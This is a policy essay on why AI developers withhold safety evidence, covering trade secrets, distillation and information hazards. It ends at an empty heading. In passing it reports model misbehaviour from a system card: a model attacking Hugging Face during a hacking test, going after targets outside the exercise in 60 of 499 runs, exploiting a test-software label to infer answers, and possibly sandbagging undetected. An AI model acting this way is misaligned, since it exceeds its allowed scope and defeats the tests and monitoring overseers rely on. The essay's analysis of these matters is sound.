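# Trade secrets and information hazards as limits on sharing AI safety evidence

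## What developers withhold and the reasons they give

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, test those models for dangerous abilities before releasing them. A typical test measures whether a model can help a novice with the laboratory work behind a biological weapon, or whether it can break into a well-defended computer on its own. The companies run many of these tests themselves and choose which outsiders may run others, so they hold most of the evidence about how dangerous their models are. They publish some of it, usually in a system card, the document that accompanies a new model and reports its tests and safeguards. They withhold the rest, saying that publication would give commercial secrets to competitors or help people build weapons and break into computers. Critics say developers give both reasons more often than the facts warrant.

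### Kinds of safety evidence

Safety evidence is anything that bears on how dangerous a model is. Its forms differ widely in what a reader, or an attacker, could do with them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers the company's most capable release to date, contains examples of most of these forms.

Scores are the simplest form of evidence. Astra correctly answered 55.78% of 322 virology troubleshooting questions. OpenAI had set its warning level at 31%, roughly what an expert at the 80th percentile scores. The test questions and the transcripts, which are the full record of what the model wrote and did, can change what a score means. OpenAI's staff read transcripts from a protein-binding test and found that some interim versions of the model had worked out how many right answers to look for, which the score alone could not have shown. Those versions had used a label in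 the test software that included the phrase "single_true".

Training details are also evidence, although they look more like engineering. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, give the example of GPT-4, an earlier OpenAI model, drawing a unicorn in TikZ, a language for producing diagrams from code. The drawing is less impressive if the training data included many TikZ drawings of animals, as it may have. Similarly, an outsider needs to know something about the training data to tell whether a model reasons its way to a dangerous answer or merely recalls it.

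The evidence also includes records of incidents and descriptions of safeguards, such as filters that block certain requests and systems that monitor for misuse. In July 2026, OpenAI's models attacked the AI-hosting company Hugging Face during a hacking test. OpenAI published a technical report on the incident and later built a new test in response. The last category is internal deliberation, which consists of the drafts, objections and recommendations through which staff decide that a model is safe enough to release. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, and the leadership decides with access to an internal report on safeguards.

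### Five ways of withholding

A developer can withhold information in several ways, which affect what the reader can learn in very different ways. In an invented example, a developer asks forty volunteers with no laboratory training to write a workable plan for growing a harmless virus. Twenty of them may use the model, and the other twenty have only web search. Eleven of the model users succeed, compared with four of the others. The difference is the model's uplift, or how much better people do at a task with its help than without it. The testers also notice that the safety filter, which should block the most sensitive questions, lets them through when a volunteer pastes them in as a spreadsheet.

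| Way of withholding | What the public could read |
|---|---|
| Marked redaction | "Eleven of 20 volunteers with the model succeeded, against 4 of 20 without it. The safety filter failed when ██████ (removed for public safety)." |
| Summary | "The model gave volunteers some help. Our filter blocked most sensitive questions." |
| Unmarked omission | "Eleven of 20 volunteers with the model succeeded, against 4 of 20 without it." |
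| Delay | Nothing on release day. The full result appears four months later, after engineers have repaired the filter. |
| Private sharing | "We gave the full results to two outside laboratories, which agreed with our conclusions." |

A reader of the redacted version knows that the filter failed and can ask how. A reader of the version with the unmarked omission learns the exact uplift but not that the filter failed. A reader of the summary can't tell how large the effect was, because "some help" fits eleven against four and five against four equally well.

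All five occur in practice. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, commits in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) to disclosing the existence of every redaction in its public risk reports, which are written arguments, with evidence, about how much risk its models pose. OpenAI describes the safeguards chapter of the Astra card as a public summary of a fuller internal document. Developers can also omit a whole document. Meta released no technical report for its flagship model Llama 4, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), an article by the researchers who score AI companies on openness each year. The same researchers report that Google published the model card and technical report for Gemini 2.5 so late that British lawmakers took up the matter.

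Developers withhold some information only temporarily. OpenAI tested Astra on software components like those in its own internal systems, and the model broke into 10 of 22 targets. All but one of the flaws in the test were unknown to the software's makers, so OpenAI is withholding the names of the affected products while it works with the makers on disclosure. OpenAI also wrote three detailed scenarios of biological or chemical attack to test its safeguards. It kept the details from the public but showed the material to a few trusted third parties for comment.

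### The stated grounds

Anthropic lists four grounds for redaction in its policy (legal obligations, intellectual property, public safety and personal privacy) and says the list is not complete. Two others come up often enough to list separately: the security of particular computer systems and the validity of the tests. The six differ mainly in who would be harmed if the information came out.

Commercial secrecy protects the developer and its investors. A competitor that reads how a company trained its model saves the cost of working it out. Bucknall and colleagues cite an estimate that technical improvements, including better model designs, halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, so a technique that rivals lack can save a developer a great deal of hardware. Some of this material may qualify as a trade secret, which is legally defined, roughly,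 as information that is valuable because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret.

Withholding information for public safety is meant to protect the possible victims of an attack, who may have no dealings with the company. The risk of harm from spreading true information is usually called an information hazard, and it is the reason OpenAI gives for keeping its three biological and chemical scenarios private. Each scenario pairs a different pathogen with a different kind of attacker.

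Security is a narrower reason for withholding evidence. In longer tests, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a widely used browser and in the core of an operating system, and built working attacks on both. OpenAI told the makers but left the product names, configurations and attack methods out of the card, because publishing them would expose anyone still running an unpatched version. The same reason applies to details of the developer's own defences, especially those protecting the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without the developer's safeguards.

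Developers also withhold test material to keep tests valid, a reason that is less familiar and perhaps the easiest to underrate. If a test's questions end up in a later model's training data, that model can score well from memory. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test built from 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, but OpenAI warned that the result may be inflated. On one task, the model failed to exploit the intended flaw, recalled a different published flaw, and used that one instead. OpenAI therefore built a second version from flaws published after the model's knowledge cutoff. A leak harms everyone who relies on the test's later scores, including the developer's own safety staff. Outside evaluators sometimes keep test questions secret too. Bucknall and colleagues point out that evaluators have reason to hide them from the developer, which could otherwise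 train on them.

Contracts and laws that limit disclosure protect different parties. A developer may have promised confidentiality to a partner that supplied data, in which case disclosure would harm the partner. It may also face export controls or national-security rules, which protect a state's interests, and it risks a penalty if it breaks them. Withholding data for privacy reasons protects individuals. For example, OpenAI measures Astra's factual errors on de-identified ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged a mistake. Publishing these conversations in full could still embarrass or expose the users.

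### From GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra

The best-known statement of these reasons is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (March 2023). The report contains pages of results, including a simulated bar exam on which the model scored around the top 10% of test takers, but very little about the model itself. OpenAI disclosed that it was a Transformer (the standard design for language models), that the training data came from public and licensed sources, and that human feedback had shaped its later training. OpenAI withheld further details of the model's size and design, the hardware, the computing power, the construction of the dataset and the training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". Bucknall and colleagues contrast this with OpenAI's paper on the preceding model, GPT-3, which described the architecture.

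A company can publish a result while withholding sensitive figures behind it. OpenAI plotted performance against computing power to show that it had predicted GPT-4's performance from much smaller models. It set GPT-4's computing power to 1 and marked the other models as fractions of it, so readers could check the shape of the curve without learning how much computing power any of the models had used.

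OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 technical report included a long system card on risks ranging from disinformation to cybersecurity, and it openly stated that it was withholding technical details. It cited both competition and safety for the whole list of withheld details, without saying which reason applied to which item. A reader cannot tell whether OpenAI thought revealing its choice of hardware would be dangerous or would only help a competitor.

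Three and a half years later, the balance has shifted toward disclosure. For its main biological tests of Astra, OpenAI gives the number of questions, the warning level, where that level came from, and two versions of the score, one of which counts every refusal as a success to avoid understating what the model knows. On a set of 60 questions about hands-on laboratory knowledge, this adjustment raises Astra's score from 63.33% to 90%, above the warning level of 80%. The card also contains results unfavourable to the company. OpenAI reports that if Astra tried to hide its abilities by deliberately failing a test, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably". The card also includes a finding by the UK's AI Security Institute that Astra, in simulated hacking exercises whose rules did not mention internet access, went after targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs.

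The reasons given for withholding information have also become more specific. OpenAI says it left out the product names because the software has not been repaired, the scenarios because they pose information hazards, and parts of the safeguards report because attackers could use the details. Six days after publication, it also removed a chart comparing models, recorded the removal in the change log, and gave the unusual reason that it wanted to reduce confusion.

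Disclosure of training details, by contrast, has shrunk. The card's section on data and training has three short paragraphs, one of them about how to read comparison scores. It mentions "diverse datasets", filtering, and a training method that teaches the model to reason before it answers. It does not give the model's size, the computing power used or a list of data sources, and it does not explain why. In 2023, OpenAI had at least stated that it was leaving such details out. The Stanford HAI researchers found the whole industry opaque about training data and computing power. Their average transparency score for 13 companies was 40 out of 100 in 2025, down from 58 the year before, though they had changed the criteria and added four companies.

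### When two grounds cover one passage

The GPT-4 report paired competition and safety loosely, but the pairing had some basis, because a single passage often falls under both. A description of the filter that screens biology questions might cover which signals it looks for, how sure it must be before it blocks a request, and what it tends to miss. A person who wants forbidden help could use the description to word a request that slips through, and a competitor could use it to build an equally good filter without months of trial and error. Bucknall and colleagues argue that leaked details about safeguards in general help people get around them. They add that these details are commercially valuable, since a company with sturdier safeguards can release a model that it would otherwise have to hold back. Model weights also raise both concerns, as do test questions about hacking, which lose their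 value as a test once they are public and may teach something harmful.

A developer may have both a commercial and a safety reason to withhold the same passage, and the two can expire at different times. The security reason for hiding a software flaw ends once users have installed the fix. A commercial reason fades as competitors find the same technique, while instructions for making a pathogen may stay dangerous for decades. If the developer gives only one of its reasons, an outsider cannot tell when the passage should become public, or whether answering the stated objection would be enough to release it. Having both reasons also lets a company with a mainly commercial motive cite public safety, which sounds better, without saying anything false.

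### Who decides

In all of these examples, the company that held the information also judged whether its reason for withholding it was good enough. OpenAI partly acknowledged this problem in 2023. It planned to show further technical details to outside parties who could advise it on weighing competition and safety against the scientific value of openness, but would still make the decision itself. Anthropic's policy goes further and requires outside review of some redacted risk reports. GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy, points out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that this requirement applies only if the model is "highly capable", which is a very high threshold, and Anthropic itself deems the report significantly redacted.

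There is a decent argument for letting developers decide what to withhold, because they know what the passage contains and can best judge what their competitors have not yet worked out. But they also have motives they would not state publicly. Bucknall and colleagues mention avoiding damage to a company's reputation and keeping training data out of sight of copyright holders. An outsider who sees only the redaction cannot tell whether the text was removed for reasons like these or because it is dangerous. Someone else, such as a hired reviewer, a regulator or a court, would have to read the withheld text to find out, and each additional reader could leak it. Most people on both sides would agree that some safety evidence should stay secret, but they disagree about whether the company that wrote it should have the final say.

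## The case for protecting commercial secrets

Companies have less reason to pay for research when they expect rivals to use the results for free. This problem is much older than AI, and the defence of commercial secrecy starts from it. Suppose a developer spends $50 million on experiments, most of them failures, before it finds a training method that halves the cost of its next model. If a rival can learn the method from a few pages of freely available description, both companies get the cheaper model, but only one has paid for the experiments.

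### Arrow's paradox

The economist Kenneth Arrow gave a classic account of why firms protect their discoveries in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962). Passing on a discovery costs very little, so once it exists, society gains most if everyone may use it free of charge. But free use leaves the discoverer with no return, so a private firm has to keep others out, either with a patent or by keeping the discovery secret. The better it succeeds, the less everyone else benefits from the discovery. Arrow regarded this as a market failure, while defenders of secrecy accept the loss in order to get the research done.

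In principle the firm could sell the discovery, which would pay for the research and spread the result. Arrow explained why such sales are difficult. A buyer doesn't know what information is worth until he has it, "but then he has in effect acquired it without cost". Economists call this Arrow's information paradox. If one developer offers another a better way of filtering training data for $20 million, the other will ask how it works, and a full answer gives the method away. If the answer is vague, the buyer has to guess the method's value from what similar methods have usually been worth. Even a completed sale is risky for the seller, because the buyer can copy the information at almost no cost and undercut him.

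A patent helps because its owner can show the invention to a buyer and still forbid its use. Arrow doubted that patents could ever cover knowledge completely. If one firm discovers that a metal resists heat, a second firm may test related metals, using the discovery without copying it. Training methods look especially hard to protect with patents, because a competitor can apply them inside its own data centre, where the inventor can't see. Fifty years later, in *The Economics of Inventive Activity over Fifty Years*, Arrow (2012) had the impression that patents mattered only for a limited range of products, such as medicines, and that licensing brought in little money. He also mentioned economists who think inventors can earn enough by knowing something that others don't. If they are right, secrecy provides much of the reward that people usually credit to patents, and a law that forces publication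 would remove it.

### How training secrets get into safety documents

An argument that a model is safe can reveal a great deal about how the company built it, because some of the premises concern its training, whereas a list of test scores reveals little.

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which announced the o1 model, describes how OpenAI taught the model its safety rules and trained it to reason about them before answering. On a set of difficult cases that included jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards), the first version of o1 responded safely 93.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for the older GPT-4o. OpenAI also claimed that a model that reasons about its rules copes better with situations unlike those in its training. To check that claim, an outsider would need to know what the training examples looked like and how closely they resembled the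 test, which a competitor building its own reasoning model would also want to know.

Data filtering raises the same conflict. A developer may argue that its model can't help anyone grow a virus because engineers removed certain virology papers from the training data. To check this, a reviewer has to know what the filter caught and missed, which reveals part of how the company processes its data. Or the developer may argue that a new model is safe because it is only slightly larger than one the public has used for a year without serious harm. The reviewer then needs to know how much larger, and competitors who saw that figure would learn how much computing power the company thought worth using. Anthropic has redacted training details from its own reports, and xAI, which makes the Grok models, has sued California over a law that requires developers to describe their training data.

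### Distillation

A competitor can also copy some of a model's abilities without finding out how its developer trained it. In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, as Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) acknowledges. The dispute is over companies that distill another company's model in violation of its terms.

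The student's developer collects questions in an area where it wants the student to improve, such as programming. It sends them to the teacher, saves the answers and throws out the bad ones. It then trains the student to reproduce the rest, one word or word fragment at a time. If the student gives the teacher's next word a probability of only 2%, the training software adjusts the student's weights to raise that probability. Over a very large number of answers, the student learns to write and solve problems more like the teacher. Many developers add a further stage, reinforcement learning, in which the student attempts problems and the software rewards correct solutions. According to a February 2026 brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, the student's final abilities depend partly on how many of the teacher's outputs its developer can obtain and how much computing power the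 developer has for training.

A model's written-out reasoning is unusually good material for training another model to imitate it. If the teacher model answers a mathematics problem with only "17", the student model gets one correct answer. If the student also gets the working, it can learn how to reach the answer, including how the teacher noticed and fixed its mistakes. *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025), which proposes a technical defence, describes competitors' harvesting of such reasoning as a strategic vulnerability for companies with leading models.

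### Why OpenAI hid o1's reasoning

o1 works through a problem in a long passage of text, called a chain of thought, before it answers. When OpenAI announced the model in September 2024, it decided to show users only a summary of that passage, written by a model. It listed three considerations: user experience, competitive advantage, and keeping open the option of monitoring the reasoning.

OpenAI also hoped to monitor the chain of thought for signs that a model was, for example, manipulating a user. Training the model to keep that text polite and within the rules might teach it to write innocent reasoning and misbehave anyway. OpenAI had to leave the reasoning alone, so it could contain material that the company did not want customers to see. OpenAI's later conduct suggests that it was sincere about this, since its *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's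 good* lists such monitoring among the company's layers of defence.

OpenAI did not explain what it meant by competitive advantage. In *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, Willison took it to mean stopping rivals from training on the model's reasoning. As a developer who builds on these models, he was unhappy with OpenAI's decision to hide it.

These reasons justify hiding o1's chain of thought from different people. The competitive reason applies to everyone with an account, because a rival could pose as any customer. The monitoring reason applies to the training process and to ordinary users, but a safety researcher could read a large sample without undermining the monitoring. The announcement included the chain of thought for several hard problems, so OpenAI evidently thought that releasing a few examples would do it little harm.

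*What Is Reasoning*, a blog post from August 2026, notes that companies now usually hide their models' reasoning, while open-weight models, which anyone can download, show it. OpenAI's users normally see the answer, a summary of the reasoning and the model's use of tools.

OpenAI's explanation has also shifted. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* mainly cited public safety, because a student model could pick up hacking skills from the teacher without the teacher's safeguards. The 2024 announcement had not mentioned this risk. OpenAI tested the effect of hiding the reasoning by training two copies of one student model on a teacher's programming and defensive security work. One copy learned from the exact reasoning and the other from the summaries a normal user sees. According to OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos*,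 the first copy usually did better at the start. After further training, it stayed ahead only at the highest level of computing power OpenAI tried, and the copy trained on summaries did better at lower levels. OpenAI concluded that hiding the reasoning can limit the transfer of hacking skills, but these results are fairly mixed support for that conclusion. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, are more doubtful and argue that such defences can give a false sense of security.

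### The complaints of 2026

Developers have repeatedly complained about distillation this year, and the numbers they report have grown. In February, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of conducting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. By October, it was accusing seven companies. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) gives Anthropic's counts, which include more than 151 million exchanges by Alibaba between May and July and 12.1 million by DeepSeek in two weeks of July.

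OpenAI made its own accusation on 30 September in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, which described an operation to extract hidden reasoning from its models and attributed a core part of the activity to people linked to Moonshot. A month later, The Information's *OpenAI's Astra Model Becomes Top Distillation Target for China's AI Labs* reported that DeepSeek and Moonshot had relied on GPT-6 Astra. The NSA, CISA and FBI support the general charge in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), which alleges that distillation lets the companies involved develop models much faster and more cheaply.

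Most of the evidence comes from the companies making the allegations or from a government that sides with them. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* reports that nobody has published server logs or account records that would let outsiders check the Astra allegations, and that Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation. The allegations mostly concern breaches of contract. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, which carries a Reuters review of more than 300 documents, adds that distillation is not illegal and can't reproduce everything a leading model can do. Still, the review found Chinese companies using it widely, which they would be unlikely to do if the outputs had no commercial value.

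The accused companies got their material by using the product in enormous quantities, and they didn't need a system card to do it. The complaints are therefore a good reason to hide raw reasoning from millions of automated requests, but hardly any reason to withhold a test result. They also aren't much reason to withhold a few dozen transcripts of a model behaving badly, which would add almost nothing to the millions of exchanges that Anthropic counted.

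### Would forced publication discourage testing?

A second argument is that requiring companies to publish everything they find could discourage them from testing. Suppose an optional test costs $1 million and has a one-in-five chance of revealing a serious flaw, and finding the flaw early would save the company $10 million in later losses. The test is worth $2 million on average, twice its cost, so a sensible company runs it. Now suppose the law requires publication, and the bad news would cost the company $8 million in lost sales. Finding the flaw then saves only $2 million, and a one-in-five chance of that is worth $400,000, less than the cost of the test. The company skips the test, and nobody learns of the flaw until it causes damage.

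The prospect of disclosure can also discourage employees from putting concerns in writing. An engineer who thinks a release is premature may put her objections in a memo if only colleagues will read it. If she expects journalists and opposing lawyers to read it too, she may raise them only in conversation. The company then has no record of her objections, and neither does an investigator who later wants to know who foresaw the problem.

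Lawmakers can answer part of this by requiring the tests themselves. A company that must measure biological uplift can't avoid a bad result by skipping the test. Lawmakers can also require companies to keep records, and let them publish results while showing staff memos only to a regulator or a court. But a law can only name tests that somebody has already thought of. OpenAI's staff were following no fixed procedure when they read Astra's transcripts and found that a label in the software had given away part of the answer. Companies can easily cut such exploratory work, and lawmakers would struggle to require it, so the argument keeps some force there. However, it rests on a prediction about incentives, and the size of the effect depends on how badly customers react when a company discloses a flaw. If they react worse to a concealed flaw, publication could encourage testing.

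### Would publishing methods speed up a race?

The last argument is that secrecy about training methods serves the public as well as shareholders, because it gives the leading developer time for safety work. A developer with a twelve-month lead can spend three months on extra safety tests and still be first. If publishing its training methods cuts that lead to two months, the same tests would put it behind. Followers would gain most from publication, and some of them may take less care.

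Critics reply that rivals often rediscover methods anyway. The o1 announcement omitted the details of the training but included charts showing that the model improved with more reinforcement learning and more time to think, so readers knew where to look. Four months later, in January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model with open weights, and published an account of its training. The American agencies allege that DeepSeek used distillation to train R1, so it isn't a clear example of rediscovery. Without an independent record of R1's training data, outsiders can't determine how much DeepSeek worked out for itself.

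Rediscovery weakens the race argument but does not defeat it, because a secret that lasts six months still gives the leading company that much time. A greater weakness is that nothing obliges the company to spend the time on safety, and it can just as well use it to train the next model sooner.

The race argument also applies poorly to safety methods. If one developer finds a better way to detect when a model is hiding its intentions, every rival that adopts it makes a serious accident less likely, and an accident at one company would probably bring public anger and new rules for all developers. Developers already act on this reasoning to some extent. OpenAI shares signs of distillation campaigns with other model providers, and the Frontier Model Forum's brief spreads similar knowledge across the industry. A developer that shares its methods does lose the commercial advantage of having stronger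 safeguards than its rivals.

Companies nevertheless publish a good deal of research without being legally required to, and discoveries have never depended solely on commercial secrecy. In 2012, Arrow himself gave the example of a group of Chinese scientists who developed an important malaria treatment from sweet wormwood, published their findings under a collective name and filed no patents. It would be rash to expect the same from a company with investors to repay, but the example shows that people sometimes do expensive and useful work without owning the result.

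### Which evidence the case covers

The commercial case for secrecy is strongest for anything a competitor could use as a recipe. Training methods, data filter designs, exact amounts of computing power and large collections of raw reasoning all fit Arrow's description because they are expensive to discover and easy to copy. Even here, a developer can often give a range or a ratio instead of an exact figure. If a developer discloses that a new model used two to three times the computing power of the last one, readers can judge most arguments based on the model's size, while competitors learn much less than they would from the full specification.

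Descriptions of safeguards are a harder case because competitors could benefit from copying the design of, for example, a biology filter. But learning that the filter failed in 12 of 300 attempts would save a competitor almost no development work, and the public needs to know the failure rate most.

The case for protecting commercial secrets gives very little support for withholding test scores, incident records and admissions of failure. In its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI chose to disclose that the model's reasoning was harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This finding doesn't help a rival build a better model. It might help the rival's sales staff, and the developer could lose money as a result. But Arrow's argument concerns the return on a discovery that others would copy, so it doesn't cover sales lost because customers read about a fault.

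## The case for withholding dangerous findings

A test result that is worthless to a competitor may still help someone plan an attack. The safety argument for secrecy therefore applies to some evidence that the commercial argument does not, including transcripts and records of failed safeguards. Its defenders argue that true statements can hurt people, and that scientists ordinarily publish whatever they find without considering this.

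### Bostrom's types of information hazard

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the standard account of information hazards in *Information Hazards* (2011), which sorts them partly by the form in which the information travels. Four of his types matter here, and all four can appear in a single report, such as a developer's report on tests of whether its model can help a novice with the laboratory work behind a biological weapon.

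A **data hazard** comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. The transcripts are the most likely place for one in the developer's report, because the model may have corrected a novice's mistakes in enough detail for a reader to follow. Several details that are harmless on their own might also combine into such data.

An **idea hazard** is a general idea that creates a risk even without details. Bostrom's example is the idea of using a fission reaction to make a bomb, which may be all the guidance a capable physicist needs. Merely showing that something is possible can also encourage others to try it. A group that had given up on a project might reconsider if a report's main finding is that novices completed a stage of it that experts thought took years of training.

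An **attention hazard** can arise even when the information is already public. There are many ways to do harm, and an attacker has to search for the effective ones. Bostrom points out that defenders who study their own greatest weaknesses do part of that search for the attacker. Evaluators do the same when they write threat models, which describe who might attack and by what route, because they concentrate on the routes that worry them most. Even if every item in a threat model came from a published journal, the selection would still save an attacker time.

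A **template hazard** comes from an example that others can copy. Bostrom's examples are a firm's way of organising its work, which a rival might imitate, and people who are bad role models. Evaluators may describe how they split a long task into stages, which stages they gave to the model and how they checked its answers. An attacker could copy this method even from a report that contained no biology.

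Redaction works well against data hazards, because an editor can black out a genetic sequence and leave the test score. It does little about an idea hazard, where the finding itself is dangerous, and it can make an attention hazard worse. Bostrom warns that clumsy suppression often backfires, because an adversary who notices it may conclude that the hidden idea is valuable. His example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. A developer that redacts only when it has found something alarming gives attackers a similar clue. It could avoid this by redacting routinely, for instance by removing the pathogen's name from every sample question, whether or not the question is dangerous.

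### Why publication is a special kind of risk

Developers can repair a failed filter and can usually take a model off their servers if it proves too dangerous, but nobody can recall a published document once strangers have copied it. A developer that is unsure about a passage can withhold it for six months and publish it after learning that it is harmless, though the public goes without the information in the meantime. If the developer publishes first and then learns that the passage is dangerous, it can do very little. Waiting therefore has some value whenever the developer expects to know more later.

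A developer that publishes a report also bears little of the harm it might do. Suppose that publishing a detailed finding would bring the developer $1 million in goodwill, with a 1-in-10,000 chance of contributing to an attack that costs $100 billion. The expected harm is $10 million, ten times the benefit. But if the developer would pay only 1% of the damage, its own expected loss is $100,000, so it still expects to gain by publishing. Economists call a cost that falls on people outside the decision an externality.

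Both points also apply to secrecy. A government that lacks the evidence may allow a release that it can't reverse, and the people harmed by a risk they weren't warned about also have no connection to the developer. The argument therefore favours delay mainly where the finding would substantially help attackers and no important decision depends on it in the meantime.

### The unilateralist's curse

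Dangerous information is more likely to be published when more people hold it. Suppose ten laboratories independently discover a general method for getting past the safeguards on AI models. Publishing it would do more harm than good, but each laboratory has a 5% chance of wrongly judging that publication is safe. The probability that all ten hold back is 0.95^10, or about 60%. This leaves a 40% chance that at least one publishes, and a single publication would do the harm. With twenty laboratories, the chance rises to 64%.

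Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. If each of *N* holders has a probability *p* of mistakenly publishing, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. They derived *p* from a simple model in which publication has some true value, negative if it does harm, and each holder estimates that value with a random error. A holder publishes if the estimate is above zero. If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and the true value is −1, each holder mistakenly publishes about 16% of the time, and with four holders the chance of publication is about one half.

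Everyone in the model means well, and their errors are as likely to be pessimistic as optimistic. But the most optimistic holder decides for all the others. Auctions have a similar problem, the winner's curse, because the highest bidder has often overestimated the item's value.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies. Holders can compare their reasoning, although with hazardous information the comparison may itself spread the hazard. A holder can also become more cautious by asking how far to trust their own estimate of the value of publishing if nobody else wanted to publish. In one version of the model, a holder should publish only if they estimate that value to be above 0.54 when there are two holders, or above 1 when there are four. Holders can also leave the decision to a vote or an institution. American microbiologists did something like this in 1974, when they paused research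 on recombinant DNA until a conference at Asilomar the following February could agree on guidelines.

The 40% figure depends on the ten laboratories making their mistakes independently. If they all consult the same experts and reason alike, they will tend to be wrong together, and the chance of publication falls towards 5%. The chance is also lower when fewer parties know the finding. If only the developer and two outside reviewers know about a flaw in its filter, the same error rate gives a 14% chance. Many findings in a system card are known to only a few parties, so the curse applies better to general methods that any competent team might discover.

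Bostrom and colleagues want individual holders of information to defer to the group, so the curse doesn't support leaving the decision to each developer either. They apply the same reasoning to anyone who can block something useful. Suppose ten companies must all consent before a joint report on accidents can appear, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly refusing. The report then has about a 40% chance of being wrongly kept from the public.

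Bostrom and colleagues raise a historical objection to their own principle. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most of the people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't, and many now admire him for it. Bostrom and colleagues concede that it is "not at all clear" that their principle would have done good overall in the past. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a critical essay, quotes this concession. They reply that people may remember the successes of those who acted alone better than the failures, and that earlier scholars may have been so deferential that a little rashness helped. They also suggest counting the views of people outside the group that holds the secret, which might have favoured Ellsberg. That suggestion is hard to apply to secrecy by developers, because outsiders would need to know roughly what the secret was before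 they could have a view on it.

### Keeping the tests valid

Some test material needs to stay private even though it would not help an attacker, because a model trained on it may answer from memory. Suppose a model can answer half of a test's 200 questions without having seen them before. If 60 of the questions and their answers were in its training data, it may get all 60 right and half of the other 140, and score 65% instead of 50%. On a test of dangerous abilities, the leak would make the model look more dangerous than it is.

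A developer can also tune a model to a test on purpose. If it trained the model to refuse the published questions, the safeguards would look stronger than they are, because a differently worded request might still get through. Bucknall and colleagues extend the point to scoring methods, since developers who know exactly how a test is scored have reason to build a model that scores well on it. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it.

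Outside evaluators have difficulty keeping test questions secret from the company whose model they are testing, because they usually have to send the questions through the company's servers, which can record them. According to Bucknall and colleagues, this is why François Chollet's team tested OpenAI's o3 only on a "semi-private" set of questions from ARC-AGI, a test of abstract reasoning, and withheld the most closely guarded set.

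A more speculative worry is that models trained on many claims that AI systems misbehave may become more likely to do so. *On closed-door AI safety research*, an essay posted on an online forum, attributes this suggestion to the researcher Alex Turner. If so, developers could filter such documents out of their training data, and the essay acknowledges that the benefits of publishing may be greater than the risk.

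The validity argument justifies withholding only the questions, the answer keys and sometimes the details of scoring. Evaluators can still publish the number of questions, the score and the human comparison without spoiling the test. Once they have replaced a test, the argument no longer applies, and they can publish the old one unless the questions are themselves dangerous.

### The rules developers and evaluators have written

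The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* (March 2025) contains the most detailed industry rules on reporting biological results. Under its precautionary principle, information should go to a wider group only when there is high confidence that sharing it there won't create a hazard.

| Who may see it | What the Forum puts there |
|---|---|
| The public | The research question, the general method, who took part, one sample question (redacted if necessary), the main findings and the study's limitations |
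| Trusted networks, such as other developers, selected researchers and government agencies | Complete threat models, detailed methods, detailed analysis of the results, and techniques used to draw out the model's full ability |
| Those who must act on it, such as the developer or a government agency | Specific weaknesses in a model, details of biological training data, and private test sets |

Some items, such as a specific weakness, can move to a tier with wider access once the developer has fixed the problem, or after a set period such as 12 months. How much to share may also depend on the results. According to the Forum, some experts want more openness when a developer claims that its model lacks a dangerous ability, because outsiders then need to check the claim and the tests have revealed little that could hurt anyone. If the model has crossed a danger threshold, researchers may publish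 little more than the overall level of risk. This precaution makes sense, but the public would see the least evidence about the most dangerous models. A report with so little detail would also hint at what the testers had found.

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) set out a standard with 28 criteria for reporting chemical and biological tests, which they refined with comments from 23 experts in government, academia, civil society and AI companies. A developer may leave out hazardous details without losing marks if it gives them to an independent party, says so in the report and includes a statement from that party. They also remove the pathogen and method from a sample question to show how redaction can work. Readers can still see how the question works, roughly how many words are missing from the answer, and that the question was of about average difficulty for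 the test.

The developers' own promises are looser. In the 2025 policies that McCaslin and colleagues quote, OpenAI promised to publish the scope of its tests, its evaluations in each category of risk and its reasons for releasing a model. Anthropic promised to publish key information about evaluation and deployment, "not including sensitive details", which leaves the company a lot of room to decide what to withhold.

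For hacking, the Frontier Model Forum promises in *AI-Cyber Workstream* that experts will review all of the group's material before publication. Under these rules, government institutes mainly read what the public can't see. The Forum includes government agencies as recipients in both restricted tiers, and McCaslin and colleagues suggest an AI safety or security institute as the independent party.

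### A label with no agreed test

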